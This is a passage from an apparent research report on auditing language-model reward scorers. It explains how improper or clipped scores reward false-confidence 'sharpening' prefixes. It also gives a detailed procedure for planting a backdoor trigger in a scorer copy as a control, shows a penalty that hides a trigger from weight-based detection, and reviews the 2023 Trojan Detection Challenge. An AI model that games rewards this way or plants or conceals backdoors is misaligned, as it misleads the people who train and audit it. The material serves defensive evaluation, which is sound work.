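In the methods of Yu and colleagues and of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the model reasons from the same prompt that it later uses to score the answer, so its reasoning adds no information in this technical sense either. The reasoning works out consequences of X that the scorer would otherwise have missed, which the formula also counts as repairing a misfit. A lift below the ceiling can therefore come from either honest reasoning or an exploit. Honest reasoning changes with the question, whereas a content-free prefix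 has to help with the same words every time.

### How a floor rewards false confidence

Suppose that ten next tokens are equally likely. An accurate scorer gives each a probability of 0.1, whose logarithm is −2.30, and Ranard's floor raises this to −2 whichever token appears. Now suppose that a prefix makes the scorer put all its probability evenly on three of the ten. Three times in ten the score is ln(1/3), or −1.10, and otherwise it is −2. The average is

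$$0.3 \times (-1.10) + 0.7 \times (-2) \approx -1.73.$$

The reward has risen by 0.27 per token, although the scorer has no new information about which token is coming and its forecast is worse. Without the floor, the same change would lower the scorer's average log-likelihood from −2.30 to −6.53, even if it still assigned 0.1% of its probability to the other seven tokens.

This is sharpening, in which the prefix makes the scorer's predictions more confident without adding information about the text. It raises the average score because no token can score below −2, which limits the loss from moving probability away from some tokens, while the remaining tokens score higher. Sharpening can raise the average even when the dropped tokens start above the −2 floor. For example, with four equally likely tokens, dropping one and dividing its probability evenly among the others raises the average clipped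 score from −1.39 to −1.32.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. Log-likelihood is proper, but adding a floor makes it improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, gives a short proof of this for a floor at a probability of 0.001. If an outcome's true probability δ is below the floor, assigning it zero probability gives a higher expected score than reporting δ, by −(1 − δ) log(1 − δ). For that floor, the gain is at most about 0.001. Ranard's floor corresponds to a probability of 0.135, and the same formula with δ = 0.1 gives a gain of 0.095 per token, which is no longer negligible.

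Choosing a different floor or a smoother curve cannot restore properness. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, cite a 1979 result by Bernardo that a proper score that depends only on the probability of the observed outcome must be the logarithm, up to constants. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) adds the condition that there are more than two possible outcomes, as there always are with tokens. Every softened score of this type therefore rewards misreporting for some distribution of targets.

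Bounded scores can be proper if they depend on the whole distribution. The Brier score, for example, is twice the probability of the observed token minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. Shao and colleagues made it practical for text by applying it one token at a time, and used it to train language models. Using it as a reward would require the scorer's full distribution at every position, which an auditor with the weights can compute but a commercial interface may not return.

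Ranard's results show that clipped and raw scores can diverge. In the toy case, the forecast with a wrong symbol gained 0.642 on the clipped score but only 0.067 in raw log-likelihood. GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts beat paper text only with the floor in place. At high reasoning, their raw lift under Qwen3-8B is −0.048. Ranard plausibly attributes this to occasional confident mistakes by the scorer, but a pure sharpening exploit would produce the same pattern. A positive clipped lift with a negative raw lift is therefore a reason to examine the strings more closely.

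A lower floor would reduce the gain from sharpening, but it would also bring back the heavy penalties that led Ranard to introduce the floor. With Kimi K2.6 as the scorer, the lift for GPT-5.4 nano at low reasoning is 0.049 with a floor of −2 and −0.017 with a floor of −5.

### What each reward formula allows

In a made-up example that shows how the formulas differ, one next token has a 60% chance of appearing and forty others have a 1% chance each. The accurate scorer assigns these same probabilities, while the sharpened scorer assigns 96% to the leading token and 0.1% to each of the others. The table gives the average reward over targets drawn from the true distribution. The rows use different scales, so only the sign of the change can be compared across all rows.

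| Reward | Accurate scorer | Sharpened scorer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −2.15 | −2.79 | −0.64 |
| Log-probability with a floor at −5 | −2.15 | −2.02 | +0.12 |
| Log-probability with a floor at −2 | −1.11 | −0.82 | +0.28 |
| Minus the square root of the log loss | −1.29 | −1.17 | +0.11 |
| Plain probability | 0.36 | 0.58 | +0.21 |
| Probability minus baseline, clipped to 0–1 | 0 | 0.22 | +0.22 |
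| Perplexity improvement, as in VR-CLI | 0 | −338 | −338 |
| Brier score | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The square-root score, one of the alternatives Ranard tried, gave the same ranking of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 nano as the floor did. This agreement is some reassurance about the benchmark's rankings but little evidence about exploits, because both scores reward sharpening.

Plain probability is the textbook example of an improper score, as in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). Brehmer and Gneiting show that for a question with two outcomes, the best report is always 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to the true probability. Averaging token probabilities, as Yu and colleagues do, creates this incentive at every position, so the ideal prefix makes the scorer certain of the most common next token. Multiplying the token probabilities into a sequence probability creates the same incentive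 for the target as a whole. If 60% of the answers in a dataset are "yes", a prefix that makes an accurate scorer certain of "yes" raises the average reward from 0.52 to 0.60. On long targets, a prefix can gain almost nothing this way, because the sequence probability stays close to zero either way.

Training results suggest that the incentive is real. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested answers sampled from a model's probabilities instead of its single most likely answer. On MATH, sampling lowered the Llama model's accuracy by nearly nine percentage points after training on log-probability, but by less than three after training on plain probability. The perplexity of the reference answers was 7.14 after training on plain probability and 2.21 after training on log-probability. The model trained on plain probability was much more confident, and when it was wrong it gave the right answer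 very little probability. Training changed the models' weights, however, so the result does not show that a prefix could sharpen a frozen scorer to the same degree.

Subtracting a baseline removes none of these exploits. The baseline is the score of the same target without Z, so it is the same for every Z and cannot change which string scores highest. Yu and colleagues also clip the difference at zero, which lets a prefix earn reward by making the scorer overconfident in an arbitrary answer. For example, if two one-token answers are equally likely and the scorer correctly gives each 50%, a prefix that moves it to 90% for one of them gains 0.4 half the time and loses 0.4 the other half, for an average of zero. Clipping removes the losses, so the average reward becomes 0.2. Over longer answers, some gains and losses cancel before the clipping, which should weaken the effect.

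Dividing log-likelihood by target length is harmless if all targets have the same length. Otherwise, each token in a short target counts for more, and a prefix can raise the average by making the scorer overestimate the probability of short targets. Suppose half the targets have one token, half have ten, and the only uncertainty is which length the target has. A scorer that correctly gives each length a probability of 1/2 averages −0.38 per token, while one that gives the short target a probability of 10/11 averages −0.17. Ranard's targets vary in length, so the ceiling holds exactly for the total log-likelihood but only approximately for the average per token.

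VR-CLI's average reward for perplexity improvement still has an upper bound, at least for targets of equal length. The reward levels off as the lift per token grows and falls ever more steeply as the lift becomes more negative, so the average reward cannot exceed the reward at the average lift. If the scorer is accurate, a fixed prefix has an average lift of zero or less, so its average reward is also zero or less.

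Ranking by perplexity is much less safe. NOVER, another method in the survey by Yang and colleagues, compares several reasoning chains for the same question and gives higher rewards to those that lower the perplexity of the reference answer. Only the order counts, so a prefix that slightly raises the likelihood of most targets comes out ahead even if it greatly lowers the likelihood of the rest. In the example from the table, the sharpened scorer beats the accurate one on 60% of targets despite its lower average log-likelihood. Ranking also magnifies small effects, since a stock phrase that adds 0.001 per token can decide the order of otherwise equal outputs.

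NOVER's formula has a separate weakness. Before computing the perplexity, it divides the average log-likelihood by a factor that grows with the length of the reasoning. If the answer's average log-likelihood is −1, lengthening the reasoning from 100 to 1,000 tokens lowers the computed perplexity from 1.20 to 1.13 without making the answer any more likely. A bonus for shorter reasoning applies only when the perplexity also improves, so it might not stop a model from padding its reasoning.

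### Choosing the size of the planted effect

The ceiling also applies to a planted copy. If the copy predicts as the original does whenever the trigger (the string that activates the exploit) is absent, its misfit to the targets is the same. Under total log-likelihood, no trigger can have an expected lift greater than that misfit. An auditor could exceed this limit only by making the copy worse at predicting text without the trigger, and the copy would then no longer be a fair stand-in for the original. The copy's score without the trigger therefore needs checking before anyone trusts the size of the lift.

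Nobody can compute the misfit directly, because q is unknown. Fine-tuning gives a lower estimate. If a fine-tuned scorer p′ assigns held-out targets a higher average log-likelihood than p does, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p'(Y)}{p(Y)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p').$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the original scorer's misfit is at least as large as the gain from fine-tuning.

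The best available comparison is Ranard's context-only fine-tuned scorer, which has a clipped lift of 0.200 per token over the empty scaffold. Some of that lift probably comes from the paper text in the prompt, which a content-free prefix would not supply. Paper text alone gives a lift of 0.096, which leaves roughly 0.1 for the fine-tuning, although the two figures come from different sets of equations. It would be reasonable to plant several effects between about 0.04 and 0.2. Even a lift of 0.04 would outweigh the benefit of high reasoning in GPT-5.5. A planted lift of 0.5 would nearly match that of the true suffix, so finding it would show very little about the search.

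These figures are a rough guide and do not set a limit. They rest on 25 papers in three fields of physics and mathematics, and a different set of targets could fit the scorer much better or worse. More training might have produced a larger gain. A string may also put the scorer into states that fine-tuning does not reach. The inequality concerns raw log-likelihood, whereas Ranard trained the adapter on an objective based on the clipped score, so some of the adapter's lift may be sharpening, which the ceiling does not cover.

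An auditor with the scorer's full output distribution could estimate the sharpening part without running a search. The auditor would take the probabilities with no prefix, raise each to a power slightly above one, rescale them to sum to one, and recompute the clipped score. Any increase comes from confidence alone, since the tokens' ranking by probability has not changed. If the increase is substantial, the auditor should plant a sharpening exploit as well as one that repairs a misfit. A search guided by raw log-likelihood would tend to reject the sharpening exploit even if it found the right string, because the exploit lowers the raw score.

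## Building a scorer with a planted exploit

The procedure here for planting an exploit in a likelihood scorer adapts methods from research on backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. Security researchers plant backdoors in classifiers and chat models to study how an attacker would plant one and how a defender could detect it. The worked example is illustrative.

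### The planting loss

The auditor chooses a trigger τ, the lift it should produce, and the kind of target it should work on, such as equation endings from physics papers. The auditor then fine-tunes a copy of the scorer on prompts with and without the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual objective, in which one loss preserves normal behaviour, another enforces the triggered behaviour, and a weight controls the backdoor's strength.

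For a likelihood scorer, let p₀ be the original and p_θ the copy, where θ stands for the copy's weights. The average difference between their predictions over a target of T tokens is

$$D_\theta(Z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid X,Z,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid X,Z,y_{<t})\big),$$

where y with the subscript "<t" means the target tokens before position t. The combined loss is

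$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{T}\log p_\theta(Y\mid X,\tau) + \lambda\, D_\theta(Z_{\text{ordinary}}) + \mu\, D_\theta(Z_{\text{near}})\right],$$

averaged over contexts, targets and auxiliary strings. The first term falls when the trigger makes the target more likely. The λ term holds the copy to the original's outputs when the trigger is absent. The μ term does the same for near-misses, which are strings that resemble the trigger but should have no special effect.

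Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, introduced a similar anchor for classifiers. They penalised the squared change in each class's raw score on clean data, and proved that for small changes the KL divergence is at most about half this penalty. Their experiments also show that average performance is a poor guide to whether a model has changed. On small photographs, a standard attack without the anchor lowered accuracy only from 94.72% to 93.58%, but the correlation between the original and backdoored models' correctness on individual images was 0.697, so they were often wrong about different images.

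The first term of the loss doesn't keep the effect from growing past the planned size. The copy could also learn to recite its training targets whenever the trigger appears. It is safer to give the copy a distribution to imitate, as Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did for chat models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a weak one otherwise. These models also served as positive controls, because Greenblatt and colleagues knew that the hidden ability was there and could test whether various kinds of further training brought it out without the password.

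The auditor of a scorer can use the original scorer as the weak model and a version adapted to the target domain, p₁, as the strong one. The first term then becomes the KL divergence between the copy's predictions after the trigger and the mixture

$$r_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,p_0 + \alpha\,p_1,$$

where p₀ and p₁ both read the prompt with nothing in the auxiliary slot. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the effect size. If the original gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and the adapted scorer gives it 0.4, an equal mixture gives it 0.3. The log-probability rises by 0.41, compared with 0.69 for the adapted scorer alone. Because the logarithm is concave, the mixture's average lift is always at least α times the adapted scorer's. It also stays below the ceiling set by the original's misfit, since the mixture is a prediction made from the same context.

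The auditor can use the same loss to plant a sharpening exploit by replacing p₁ with the original's predictions, raised to a power above one and rescaled.

### A trigger that switches on a domain-adapted scorer

Suppose the auditor wants to test a search on Ranard's equation benchmark, with Qwen3-8B as the scorer. The auditor splits the 138 papers into three groups: 60 for adapting the scorer, 40 for planting the exploit and 38 for testing. The groups must not overlap, because an adapted scorer is unusually confident about papers it has already seen. If the auditor planted the exploit with those same papers, the copy would learn this false confidence.

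1. Train a low-rank adapter on the first 60 papers to predict equation endings with the auxiliary slot empty. This gives p₁. Suppose that it raises the average log-likelihood on the test papers by 0.12 per token.
2. Choose a trigger, say "copper thesis window", and check how many tokens it takes up. Set α to 1 for the full effect, or to about a third for a lift of at least 0.04.
3. Return to the original weights and train a second adapter on the 40 planting papers. A quarter of the prompts contain the trigger, half contain ordinary strings, and a quarter contain near-misses such as "copper thesis door" or "window copper".
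4. Merge the second adapter into the weights to produce the planted copy.

The ordinary strings should include random tokens as well as an empty slot, paper text and real forecasts, because a gradient-guided search spends most of its time on gibberish. If the auditor anchors the copy only on readable text, the copy's scores for gibberish may drift, and the search could be optimizing a very different function from the original scorer's.

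The scaffold also makes the scorer more likely to copy whatever is in the slot. In the original scorer, "copper thesis window" would probably make an equation ending slightly less likely. The planted behaviour has to override this copying for the trigger, while near-misses should still lower the score as they did before. A string is therefore inert if it has the same effect in the modified copy as in the original, even if that effect isn't zero.

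### Putting the exploit in the code

The auditor can plant an exploit much more simply by leaving the language model alone and making the program that computes the reward add 0.1 whenever the auxiliary string contains the trigger. This takes a few minutes, produces exactly the planned effect and doesn't affect the scores of other strings.

But a gradient-guided search cannot follow such a rule, because it computes derivatives through the language model and the rule is outside the model. Even if the search could differentiate the rule, the bonus is constant wherever the trigger is absent, so its derivative there is zero. The search would follow the original scorer's gradient and find the trigger only by chance.

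A coded rule therefore tests only black-box search, and its difficulty is hard to set sensibly. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random 20-token string contains a particular token about once in 7,500 attempts and a particular pair of adjacent tokens about once in 1.2 billion. One extra token makes a trivial exploit hopeless to find, unless the rule gives partial credit for part of the trigger. Partial credit fairly tests whether a black-box search can follow a gradually rising score, but the auditor has chosen how the score rises, and a language model's score may rise in a completely different way.

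No published study appears to have used a rule in reward code as a control. The closest study is *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), which puts an image backdoor in an extra layer of the network. When the experimenters removed that layer and trained an ordinary network on images with the same trigger, the network did not learn to respond to it. A trigger written into the program can therefore be one that a model would not learn from training.

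Coded rules are still useful for testing the pipeline around the search. If the auditor inserts the trigger by hand and the pipeline doesn't record the bonus, or a later filter discards the string, there is no point in training a planted copy until the problem is fixed.

### Checking the copy before using it

Backdoor researchers usually accept a planted model based on two rates. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the trigger produces the target behaviour, which should be close to 100%, and how often clean prompts do, which should be close to zero. A likelihood scorer has no yes-or-no behaviour to count, so the auditor has to compare average lifts. The table uses invented figures to show the pattern the worked example should produce. Each entry is the average log-likelihood per token on the test papers, relative to the original scorer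 with an empty slot.

| String in the auxiliary slot | Original | Clean fine-tuned control | Planted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary forecast | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Near-miss | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Trigger | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The auditor first measures the exploit's effect on held-out targets, because an exploit that works only on the planting papers is a memorised list. In Ranard's data, the standard error for the paper-text control implies that lift varies between equations with a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the planted lift varies as much, testing ten equations from each of 38 papers would give a standard error of about 0.008, which is precise enough for a planned lift of 0.04. When the reward under audit has a floor, the auditor also needs to measure the effect with the floor in place, since the guarantee about α covers only plain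 log-likelihood.

When the trigger is absent, the copy's scores should match the original's on each target as well as on average, because an average can hide large individual differences, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' photographs. Testing should use new near-misses, because a copy may learn to ignore the ones it saw in training and still respond to others.

The clean fine-tuned control is a scorer that the auditor fine-tunes in the same way but without the trigger. *When the World Lies* (2026) uses a similar control. It plants backdoors in world models, networks that predict the results of a robot's actions, and tests the same trigger on matched clean models. In one arm-reaching task, the trigger lowered the clean model's success rate from 81% to 52%, although it did not steer the arm towards the attacker's chosen action. Without the clean model, one might have attributed the trigger's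 whole effect to the backdoor.

If the auditor makes this control by only deleting the trigger term from the loss, training changes nothing, because the copy starts out identical to the original and the remaining terms are already zero. One solution is to train the same switch onto a marker elsewhere in the prompt, where the search cannot write. The weights then change by a similar amount, but the auxiliary slot contains no planted exploit. The marker must also appear in the slot as a near-miss, because models often respond to a trigger wherever it occurs. If the search later finds a string that scores high in both the planted copy and this control, that string is not the planted exploit.

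### Settings that make the control easier or harder

**Trigger length** has the most obvious influence. An auditor can find a one-token trigger by scoring every token in the vocabulary, which takes 3 million scorings at 20 targets per token. Any search with that budget should pass. Three tokens allow about 3 × 10¹⁵ combinations, so the search needs some guidance. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a paper on reconstructing triggers in text-classification tasks, compares a single token, "mb", with the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously". Several older methods reconstructed "mb" in some settings but fell furthest behind the paper's method on the phrase.

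Longer triggers make it easier to plant an exploit that rarely activates on ordinary queries. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the planted behaviour appeared on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary queries with one-word triggers, depending on the model, and on 0.3% or less with two-word triggers.

**Naturalness** affects how well the trigger stays separate from ordinary text. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares triggers on Qwen3-8B, the model used in the worked example. Phrases from formatted prompts, such as "Answer Choices: (A)", produced the planted behaviour in 94–95% of cases, compared with 0–18% without them. When the triggers were medical phrases such as "presents to the emergency department", the behaviour appeared in 28–29% of cases without the trigger, close to the 32% for a model trained to show it unconditionally. A stock phrase from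 physics papers would probably be an equally poor trigger for a physics scorer.

Training can plant most kinds of trigger. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tried answer formatting, rare tokens, invisible characters and text about AI, each in 5% of the poisoned benchmark. Success ranged from 86.4% for invisible characters to 99.2% for text about AI. The auditor can therefore choose a trigger that tests each search fairly, such as a fluent sentence for a search that writes English or a string of unrelated tokens for one that swaps tokens. Testing both searches requires both kinds of trigger.

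**Effect size** matters because searches score candidates on a limited number of targets. With a standard deviation of 0.16, the average over 20 targets has a standard error of about 0.036. A planted lift of 0.04 would barely stand out from the noise, so a search could try the right string and still miss it. A lift of 0.2 would be more than five standard errors from zero.

**The share of triggered training data** mainly affects how well the copy learns the trigger and how much its other behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues show that when this share is small, the weights change roughly in proportion to it. Too little triggered data makes the effect smaller than planned, and too much makes trigger-free scores harder to preserve. Published shares are often low, such as 5% in the benchmark experiment above, but an auditor who controls the whole training run can adjust the share until the copy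 passes its checks.

**Tolerance of variants** is the hardest setting to control, because models tend to learn a looser rule than intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several chat models, then tested random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), one token triggered the behaviour about half the time. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also work and that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect.

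Adding near-misses to the training data as counterexamples reduces this looseness. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), the behaviour was supposed to require two words in different parts of the prompt. Without enough counterexamples, the models misfired in almost every situation tested. Counterexamples may not prevent every misfire, though. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used a bandana as the trigger for a face-recognition model and added correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas to the training data. This greatly reduced the false activations but did not eliminate them.

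Making every near-miss inert would define the planted exploit precisely, but it would also remove the partial rewards that lead a search towards the trigger, leaving one working string among 3 × 10¹⁵. Near-misses of real content-free prefixes probably still have some effect. For example, Ranard's sentence about "equations involving some sums" would presumably keep much of its effect if someone changed one word.

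A compromise is to let the effect grow with the number of trigger tokens present. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) shows that training can do this in chat models. It divides an eight-token trigger into four stages, one for every two tokens, each with its own behaviour. The models showed the correct behaviour for each stage 99.90% of the time on one reasoning benchmark, and 99.04% with triggers of 12 or 16 tokens. In a scorer, the auditor could raise α in steps, say to 0.3 with one trigger token, 0.6 with two and 1 with all three.

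This can make the control too easy instead. If one common token produces a third of the effect, random search will soon find it, and a weak search will then add the others one at a time. As with the image classifiers, the auditor should run random search with the same number of queries and prefer settings at which random search usually fails. Several planted copies with different settings are more informative than one because they show where the search stops working.

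### Finding the trigger without searching

A planted exploit leaves traces in the model that a naturally occurring one may not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned models with their originals on ordinary web text. They translated the difference in the models' internal activations on the first few tokens into words, which often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, using at most five test prompts. Without it, the best agent managed 39%, even with 50 prompts.

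Minder and colleagues think the traces come from training on text about a single topic. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of them, although in one small Llama model it also weakened the planted facts. They recommend using as much unrelated text as possible without losing the planted behaviour, which would be sensible for a scorer too.

Planted models can also repeat their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted backdoored chat models with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and sampled 510 outputs from each model under different settings. Many outputs contained complete training examples, including the trigger. By testing fragments of this text, they detected 36 of 41 models that had a fixed planted response, with no false alarms on the clean models. How well the method works depends on the kind of trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via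 Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series, and only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to it. The planting loss for a scorer covers only the target's tokens, so the copy is not trained to write the trigger. That should reduce the leak, but the auditor can check by running the extraction.

The most direct shortcut is to examine the suspect model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted triggers in small language models that answered questions about capital cities. A model normally gave the correct capital even if the user suggested a wrong one, but it agreed with the user after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar then tried to read the phrase from the change in the weights.

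For each early layer l and each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\big\lVert \Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k]\big\rVert, \qquad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference model, the sum runs over the matrices that receive the token's representation, and x is that representation in the base model. Every fine-tune of the same base model amplifies similar tokens, so the raw value σ is not very useful. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared several clean fine-tunes with one another, computed each token's mean μ and standard deviation s, and used these to convert the suspect's values into standard scores. The method returns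 the token with the highest score in any layer it reads, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

A method passes only if its top candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens. A synonym or a place in the top five does not count. The training data also contained decoys, which were phrases that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". A method that detected only that some opening phrases were special could return a decoy's word and fail.

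On two kinds of model with around 360 million parameters, the method succeeded for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" ahead of more than 49,000 other tokens. In an ablation on three other triggers, the method recovered all three using standard scores and none using raw values.

The decoys are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because each word of the trigger also appears in two of them. "Ledger" therefore appears in more of the opening phrases than "tally", and some of the signal may come from exposure alone. In one of Khilar's earlier experiments, recovery fell from six out of six to four out of six when the reference model had also been exposed to the phrases. Both misses were words from decoys, but exposure does not explain the four words that were still recovered. Khilar tested the full method only on models of up to half a billion parameters,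 so it may not work on an eight-billion-parameter scorer with a low-rank adapter.

Someone who knows the method can hide the trigger from it. Khilar added the square of the trigger's σ to the planting loss as a penalty. The method then failed on both test triggers at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy was unchanged. But the trigger still ranked first in at least one individual part of each of the eight penalised models, so a slightly different method might find it. The penalty also changes the early layers, which could make the copy easier or harder to search.

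Forbidding these shortcuts is better than trying to hide the planted exploit from them. Comparing weights works only because the planted copy has a known clean predecessor. The original scorer has no version from before its exploits appeared, so a search that passes the control this way hasn't shown that it can find the original's exploits. The same is true of comparing token embeddings, which teams in a backdoor-finding competition have done. Memory extraction can be run on the original scorer, but an exploit that nobody planted has no set of training examples to leak.

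The search should therefore receive only the planted copy with the adapter already merged, because a separate adapter file is the weight difference. The search may use the copy's derivatives, since it can use the original's derivatives when searching the original. It may not use the original's weights, clean fine-tunes, planting data or text extracted from the copy's memory. Anyone can download a public model like Qwen3-8B, so the auditor should run the search code without network access. If the scorer under audit is a fine-tuned version of a public model, reading its weights is a reasonable extra check on that fine-tuning, but the result belongs in a separate part of the audit.

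## What counts as finding the planted exploit

If an auditor plants "copper thesis window" in a copy of the scorer, the search probably won't return those three words, but it may return a different string that raises the likelihood of unseen equations almost as much. The auditor's definition of recovery determines whether that string counts as a success, and the auditor has to choose that definition before running the search.

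### Exact and functional recovery

Exact recovery means that the search returns the planted trigger itself, or most of its tokens. Functional recovery means that it returns any string that produces the planted effect at a stated strength. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, define functional recovery formally for image classifiers. They measure how often a candidate pattern moves images from other classes to the attacker's label, and accept any pattern whose success rate reaches a threshold τ. For a likelihood scorer with weights θ, the average lift can take the place of the success rate:

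$$g_\theta(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_\theta(X,z) - L_\theta(X)\big], \qquad \mathcal{F}_\tau = \{z : g_\theta(z) \ge \tau\}.$$

The average is over contexts and targets that the search did not use, and if the reward has a floor, L includes it. The search succeeds if it returns any member of the set. The trigger in the earlier worked example has a lift of 0.12, so a reasonable threshold might be half of that, 0.06.

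A reward audit needs functional recovery because training rewards a system for any string that raises the score, whether or not an auditor planted it. Exact matching would also accept strings that do nothing. For example, "Copper thesis door" contains two of the trigger's three words, but the planting loss trained the copy to give it no special effect. An exact match can also come without a search, as when Khilar read trigger tokens from a model's weights without running the model.

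Exact recovery matters more in security work, where a defender may want to know which phrase an attacker is using to block or trace it. An exact match also leaves the auditor little doubt about which exploit the search found, because a search is very unlikely to produce three unrelated planted words by luck. If a different string works, the auditor has to find out whether it works through the planted exploit or something else.

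### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

A competition at the NeurIPS 2023 conference measured both kinds of recovery on the same models. The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and planted 1,000 triggers in each. Ten triggers led to each of 100 harmful strings, and most of the triggers were innocent-looking text. For example, a sentence about investing made the model write a command that would damage a computer's settings.

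*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to find triggers planted in a model. Competitors received the weights of the planted and original models, all 100 intended outputs, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 outputs. Their submissions received two scores. The functional score measured how closely the model's output on a submitted string matched the intended output. The exact score, called recall, compared each planted trigger with the most similar string submitted for the same output. Both used BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share.

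| Method, on the 1.4-billion-parameter model | Functional score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, as tuned by the winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, by the winners Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), reports that nobody exceeded 17% on recall and that random inputs scored about 14–16% through lucky overlaps. Recall counts the best of several guesses for each trigger, which makes such luck more likely. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best result in the challenge only 0.027 above the random baseline. It suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but this is untested.

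The functional score was far more useful than recall for judging a search. The published and tuned versions of GCG differed by more than 90 percentage points on the functional score. On recall they were within six points of each other, and the published version scored below random guessing. An auditor who relied on recall would have concluded that every search in the table was useless.

Much of the improvement came from ordinary tuning. Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 on a single GPU by changing GCG's settings. They also changed its objective to concentrate on the least likely token of the output, because one wrong token can change the rest of the text. This change would make less sense for a likelihood scorer, whose reward is usually an average over all the tokens. The tuning would probably carry over, so an auditor who uses GCG's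 published settings may be testing a much weaker search than necessary.

The functional score had a serious gap because it measured only whether a string produced the output, not whether the string used anything the organisers had planted. A good search can force a chosen output from a model with no backdoor, as GCG did with Vicuna. Straznickas and colleagues use the term "unintended triggers" for strings that work but were not planted. They write that some might already exist in the base model, but that many are a side effect of the training that inserts the intended triggers. A score of 98.7% could therefore partly reflect such side effects and weaknesses already in the base model, in unknown proportions.

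### How tightly a trigger is planted

The winners attributed the poor recall to the intended triggers not being the best strings for producing their outputs. They tested this by starting GCG at an intended trigger and checking whether it found a better string nearby. If it found none, the trigger was a local optimum, and they considered it tightly planted. In a model from the competition's development phase, only 5.5% of the intended triggers were local optima. The organisers then used a form of adversarial training to make triggers harder to find, and the share rose to about 33% in the test-phase model.

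The remaining triggers were often far from optimal. Fifty steps of GCG from an intended trigger made the output more likely, reducing the magnitude of its log-probability by 30% in the test-phase model and 70% in the earlier one. A search that follows the score would have moved away from most of the intended triggers even if it had started on them. Exact recovery is therefore an unfair test of such a search, which would have to return a lower-scoring string to pass.

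A scorer's auditor can run the same check by starting the search at "copper thesis window". If the search quickly moves to a string with a lift of 0.2, the copy contains a stronger and perhaps easier exploit than the one the auditor meant to plant. The difficulty of the control depends on how many strings work and how strongly, so the trigger's length alone is a poor guide. The winners' other measure, how often and how soon a search from random starting points succeeds, is closer to what the auditor wants to know.

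Tighter planting isn't always better, because a trigger may be harder to find than any natural exploit if near-matches earn no partial reward. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports a related problem with methods that reconstruct triggers, whose success depends heavily on how intensely the model was trained on the poisoned data. Training more aggressively or more conservatively than the default made backdoors significantly harder to detect. A recovery result is therefore hard to interpret unless the planting settings are reported with it.

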